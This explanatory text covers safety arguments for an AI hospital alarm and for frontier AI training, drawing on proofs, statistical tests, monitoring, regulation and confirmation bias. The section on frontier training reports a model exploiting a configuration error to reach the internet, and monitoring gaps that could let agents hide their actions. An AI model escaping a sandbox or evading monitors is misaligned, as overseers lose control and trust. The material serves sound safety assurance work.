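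Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the training process, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They argue that a serious disaster would require the predictor to underestimate harm in many related questions at once. If its errors on 50 questions were independent and equally likely to go in either direction, the chance of 50 underestimates would be about 10⁻¹⁵. Real errors are not independent, because they come from the same data and network. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that training does not favour dangerous combinations of errors.

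This addresses the fear that the predictor itself might deceive people, but not most of the other objections. The proof does not cover misuse or errors caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures safety against the ideal posterior rather than the real world, so it misses dangers that the data do not reveal. The paper sets out requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but does not give a finished algorithm.

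## Combining proofs, tests and monitoring in one safety argument

The hospital now has several kinds of evidence about its alarm, but none is enough alone. A proof covers only the simple parts of the system, a test measures how the alarm performed on past patients, and a monitor signals a problem only after the alarm has missed people. A safety argument, which most engineers call a safety case, combines such evidence in a structured case that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It links each claim to its evidence and assumptions.

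According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers start a safety case while designing the system and revise it until the system goes out of service.

It is easy to leave out the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI systems in which the claim "no risk of novel cyberattack" rests directly on evidence. The hospital would make the same mistake if it concluded that "the alarm is safe" directly from "80 misses in 2,000 cases". Its argument also needs a reason to think that next year's patients will resemble those 2,000.

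### An argument for the hospital alarm

Nobody can promise that the miss rate will never rise, so the main claim has to cover that possibility. The hospital could claim that its alarm misses at most 5% of urgent patients and that, if the rate rises well above 5%, staff will notice and switch to regular nurse checks. The table divides this claim into smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
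|---|---|---|
| If the alarm is off or cannot work properly, the ward's software schedules nurse checks for every inpatient | Proof about the switching program | The running program matches the proof, and nurses carry out the checks |
| The nurse checks catch enough urgent patients | Test on wards that do not use the alarm | Nurses elsewhere are equally good at it and stay in practice |
| The first version misses at most 5% | 80 misses in 2,000 cases, an upper bound of 4.8% | Future patients resemble the test patients, and the recorded outcomes are correct |
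| Every later version also meets the limit | A new test for each update, at stricter and stricter levels | The same, and developers have not learned from the test cases |
| The hospital notices if the miss rate rises well above 5% | Betting test on the misses | Staff learn the outcomes, including those of patients without an alert |

The switching program is simple enough to prove correct. Suppose it receives three yes-or-no signals: whether the alarm is on, whether all readings are within their permitted ranges, and whether the latest score is recent. The program must schedule nurse checks in all but one of the eight possible combinations, and a computer can go through all eight. Retraining the alarm does not affect this proof, because the program does not contain the model.

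However, the proof only shows that the checks appear on the schedule. If nurse checks alone miss 12% of urgent patients, switching off an alarm that misses 10% means that more urgent patients are missed. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes verification, which checks whether developers built the system right, from validation, which checks whether they built the right system. The proof verifies the switching program, but validating the decision to fall back on nurses requires evidence about patients.

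The hospital can also combine the alarm's error rate with those of other safeguards. Bensalem and colleagues note that a model's error rate on the operational distribution matches a reliability measure in IEC 61508, an international safety standard. If the alarm misses 5% of urgent patients and nurses independently notice 60% of these, 2% of urgent patients go unnoticed. But if nurses miss the same patients as the alarm because those patients' readings look normal, as many as 5% could go unnoticed.

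### How proofs and statistics differ in the argument

The table compares what formal verification and statistical assurance can contribute.

| | Formal verification | Statistical assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A mathematical model of a program or network | The error rate of one version in one population |
| Cases covered | Every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has seen | The population as a whole, but no particular patient |
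| Assumptions | The model matches the real system, and the specification expresses what people want | Future cases resemble the test cases or differ in a stated way, and the outcomes are correct |
| Behaviour under change | Stays true when inputs become more or less common, but is useless outside the set and can be harmful if the right answer changes | Can become false without anyone noticing |
| Cost after an update | None if the update leaves the proved program alone; otherwise a new run of the verifier, which may fail on a large network | A new test, often with thousands of urgent cases |
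| How failure shows | A counterexample, or an accident that the specification did not cover | More errors than expected, once enough outcomes are known |

Engineers should therefore use proofs for the parts that must work whatever the model does, such as the switch to the fallback, and statistics for the model itself.

### Accounting for errors and harm

The argument includes three errors that each have a probability of at most 5%: the hospital releases a first version whose miss rate is above the limit, it ever approves such a version as an update, or the monitor ever raises a false alarm. These bounds don't show how many patients the alarm will miss before the hospital reacts to a real problem.

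Suppose the miss rate jumps to 10%. The monitor needs about 145 urgent cases to signal, and another 60 arrive while doctors are still establishing the outcomes. Over these roughly five weeks, the alarm misses about 20 of the 205 patients, about 10 more than the limit would have allowed.

This figure is optimistic, because the typical delay is 145 cases only if the jump comes just after the test begins. The table gives the excess misses if the alarm has worked well for 1,000 urgent cases before the jump, again allowing for 60 more cases while outcomes arrive.

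| Monitoring method | Delay until the signal | Excess misses |
|---|---|---|
| One test from the start | 1,300 cases | 68 |
| Restarts that share one stake | 810 cases | 44 |
| Restarts with full stakes | 450 cases | 26 |

The fastest of these methods will eventually raise a false alarm, so the hospital has to accept more false alarms if it wants fewer excess misses.

The three error probabilities add up to 15%. If all the assumptions are true, this sum is an upper bound on the probability that at least one of the three errors occurs. It is not the probability that a patient comes to harm, or even that the alarm in use is bad, because it counts both false alarms, which can occur only while the alarm meets its limit, and wrong releases, which can occur only if it does not.

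The hospital can't work out how many approved alarms are bad without knowing how many bad ones developers submit. Suppose they submit 100 alarms, of which 20 are bad, with a miss rate just above 5%, and 80 are good, with a miss rate of 4%. About one bad alarm passes the test, along with about 53 good ones, because a good alarm fails one time in three. About 2% of the approved alarms are then bad. If 80 of the 100 are bad instead, the same test passes about four bad alarms and 13 good ones, so about 23% of the approved alarms are bad.

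The number of excess misses can't be added either, because it is a count of patients and depends on a jump occurring. To turn it into an average rate, the hospital has to assume how often jumps occur. If the miss rate jumps from 4% to 10% once every 8,000 urgent cases (four years), and stays there for 205 cases until staff restore the old rate, the average miss rate rises to about 4.2%. If it jumps once every 1,000 cases, the average rises to 5.2%, and the hospital breaks its limit even though the monitor detects every jump on schedule.

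### Defending an assumption that has no confidence level

No test of past cases gives a confidence level for the claim that future patients will be similar. The hospital can still defend this assumption, but it should first state the assumption specifically enough for staff to notice when it becomes false. For example, instead of "patients will stay similar", it could say that patients over 80 make up at most 12% of urgent cases and that no ward starts giving fever-reducing drugs routinely.

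The hospital should then calculate how far the assumption can be violated before the claim fails. If it knows nothing about the form of the shift, an upper bound of 4.8% allows a total variation distance of only 0.002. If only the age mix changes, the hospital should start to worry when older patients make up about 12% of urgent cases, because the 95% upper bound passes 5% at that point, well before the estimated miss rate does.

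Back-tests, experience at similar hospitals and a list of planned changes can all support the assumption. Doctors may also be willing to put a number on it. If they judge that it has a 10% probability of being false, then

P(bound is wrong) ≤ P(assumption is false) + P(bound is wrong if the assumption is true) = 10% + 5% = 15%.

A larger test that reduces the 5% to 1% lowers the total only to 11%. The hospital would do better to investigate the assumption. It should also state that the 10% is a judgement, because no sample supports it.

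It also helps if another part of the argument does not need the same assumption. The betting test remains valid however the patients change, so it can reveal that the release test no longer applies. But both tests need outcomes to be recorded correctly. If the hospital does not record emergencies in patients who were transferred elsewhere, the release test, the update tests and the monitor will all make the alarm look better than it is. An independent check of a few hundred patient files may be more useful than another monitor.

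### What regulators and standards require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how medical device manufacturers can get approval for future updates in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make these changes without a new application.

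The guidance is not binding, but departing from an authorised plan will probably require a new application. The table shows how the December 2024 edition treats the methods described so far. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the August 2025 edition also includes statistical plans, monitoring and criteria for returning to an earlier version.

| Method | Treatment in the FDA's guidance |
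|---|---|
| Keeping test data away from developers | Recommended |
| Setting acceptance criteria before the test | Recommended, and a version that fails should not go into use |
| Comparing a new version with both the original and the latest one | Recommended |
| Automatic updates | Possible, preferably within stated boundaries |
| Monitoring in use | Expected, but the manufacturer chooses the method |
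| One error budget for all updates | Not mentioned |
| Betting tests, conformal prediction, formal proofs about the model | Not mentioned, so neither required nor excluded |

Comparing each version with the original limits bio-creep, but the FDA's guidance leaves other statistical problems to manufacturers. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will avoid learning from it, but doesn't prescribe a correction. It also allows a second test if the cause of a failure is unrelated to the plan, which can give a bad version another chance to pass.

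One of the FDA's invented examples closely resembles the hospital alarm. A manufacturer retrains an intensive-care alarm to reduce false alerts, and the new version's sensitivity may be lower than the original's by no more than a fixed margin. If it meets this condition, it can go into use, although the hospital would also have to test it against the 5% limit. If the manufacturer also wants to claim that the alarm predicts instability in advance, which the plan did not mention, it needs a new application.

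The FDA has not settled how manufacturers should monitor devices in use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) invited suggestions until December 2025 on how to measure performance, detect drift and decide when to investigate. According to the request, testing on past data and fixed benchmarks can establish a starting point but is not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. The document is explicitly not guidance, so it creates no duties.

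The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written monitoring plan, under which they collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, and to report serious incidents. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment do not require a new assessment. This resembles the FDA's approach. The act does not prescribe a statistical test or a confidence level. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which probably includes the hospital alarm.

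For vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without one, for example because a system performs poorly in some conditions or its specification is incomplete. Most harmful shifts belong under ISO 21448, because the system still works as designed but conditions have changed. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, goes further and requires a safety case, together with measurements in use that can show when the case no longer holds. It leaves the choice of methods and acceptable risk largely to the developer. In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues criticized existing standards for offering only high-level principles. A developer who complies with them may therefore still have to decide, for example, how large a shift to allow for.

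### Safety cases for a model in training

Safety arguments are harder to make when the system changes during the activity they are meant to cover. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI models should explain why a system is safe enough to develop, not only to release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied this idea to reinforcement learning. OpenAI wants to require structured safety documentation before any such training run of a frontier model continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

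The proposal followed several incidents. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access in September.

*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes the main safeguards. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, contain them in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), and monitor their actions live. They should also use checkpoints, saved copies of the model from the current run, to attack the sandboxes. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that several senior managers should review each case and that any of them should be able to veto the run. The run should pause automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert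 in time.

The hospital can test a new version of its alarm before anyone relies on it, but a model in reinforcement learning already acts while it changes, though inside a sandbox. A checkpoint's failure to break out of the sandbox is evidence about that checkpoint only. To extend this evidence to the next week of training, the developer has to assume a limit on how much the model's abilities will grow before the next review. This is like assuming a drift rate, but nobody knows how to measure the growth in abilities reliably, and a new ability may appear suddenly.

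Containment can avoid this assumption because it does not depend on the model's parameters. If a computer has no connection to the internet, no version of the model can get online from it. But a computer believed to be offline may still be connected, as the configuration error showed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) recommends training frontier models without live internet access, but warns against relying on sandboxes alone.

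A model might hide its actions from a statistical monitor. The hospital doesn't have this problem, because patients don't try to keep their emergencies out of the records. The Straits Times reports that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A betting test cannot count violations that are never logged. A delay of 205 cases would also be unacceptable if a single action could cause a disaster, so an automatic pause after one serious alert makes more sense here than waiting for statistical evidence.

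OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, three days after publishing its proposal. In November it announced that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves from internal use to release.

### The risk of confirmation bias

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, so they may look for evidence in its favour and overlook evidence against it. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify serious dangers, partly because its writers assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

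Critics see the same danger in safety cases for AI. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer needs only one compelling case and can then stop testing.

Feakins and colleagues reply that these objections apply to "paper safety", meaning documents that merely confirm a decision already made. In established practice, engineers collect evidence about risks from the first design onwards and continue the evaluation after release. They add that many safety cases for frontier AI fall short of this, because developers build a model first and then argue that it is safe on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, they say, is safe because of the decisions engineers made throughout its development,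 in which testing is only one step.

This answers Bowen and colleagues' claim that testing can stop, but it is less convincing as a defence against bias. Rules for good practice do not ensure that people follow them, and the Nimrod also had a safety case. The comparison with engines is also limited, because engineers know which design decisions make an engine safer, whereas developers of large neural networks have few comparable rules and so must rely more on tests.

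Fixing the criteria in advance, as the FDA recommends, gives some protection against bias. Suppose the hospital could justify five ways of analysing the test, each with a 5% chance of passing a bad alarm. If the results were independent and the hospital reported only the most favourable one, a bad alarm would pass 23% of the time.

Another remedy is to have someone else argue that the system is dangerous. Some proposals for AI would have reviewers read this argument, called a "risk case", alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither objection shows that a counterargument would be useless, and the Nimrod's safety case would have benefited from one.

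OpenAI's veto rule lets several managers stop a run, but they may all make the same mistake. If each of three managers had a 20% chance of approving an unsafe run and their errors were independent, all three would approve it less than 1% of the time. But they work for the same company and read the same document, so their errors may not be independent. Outsiders who can examine the system itself are more likely to find what its developers missed, as METR and Redwood did. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their findings.
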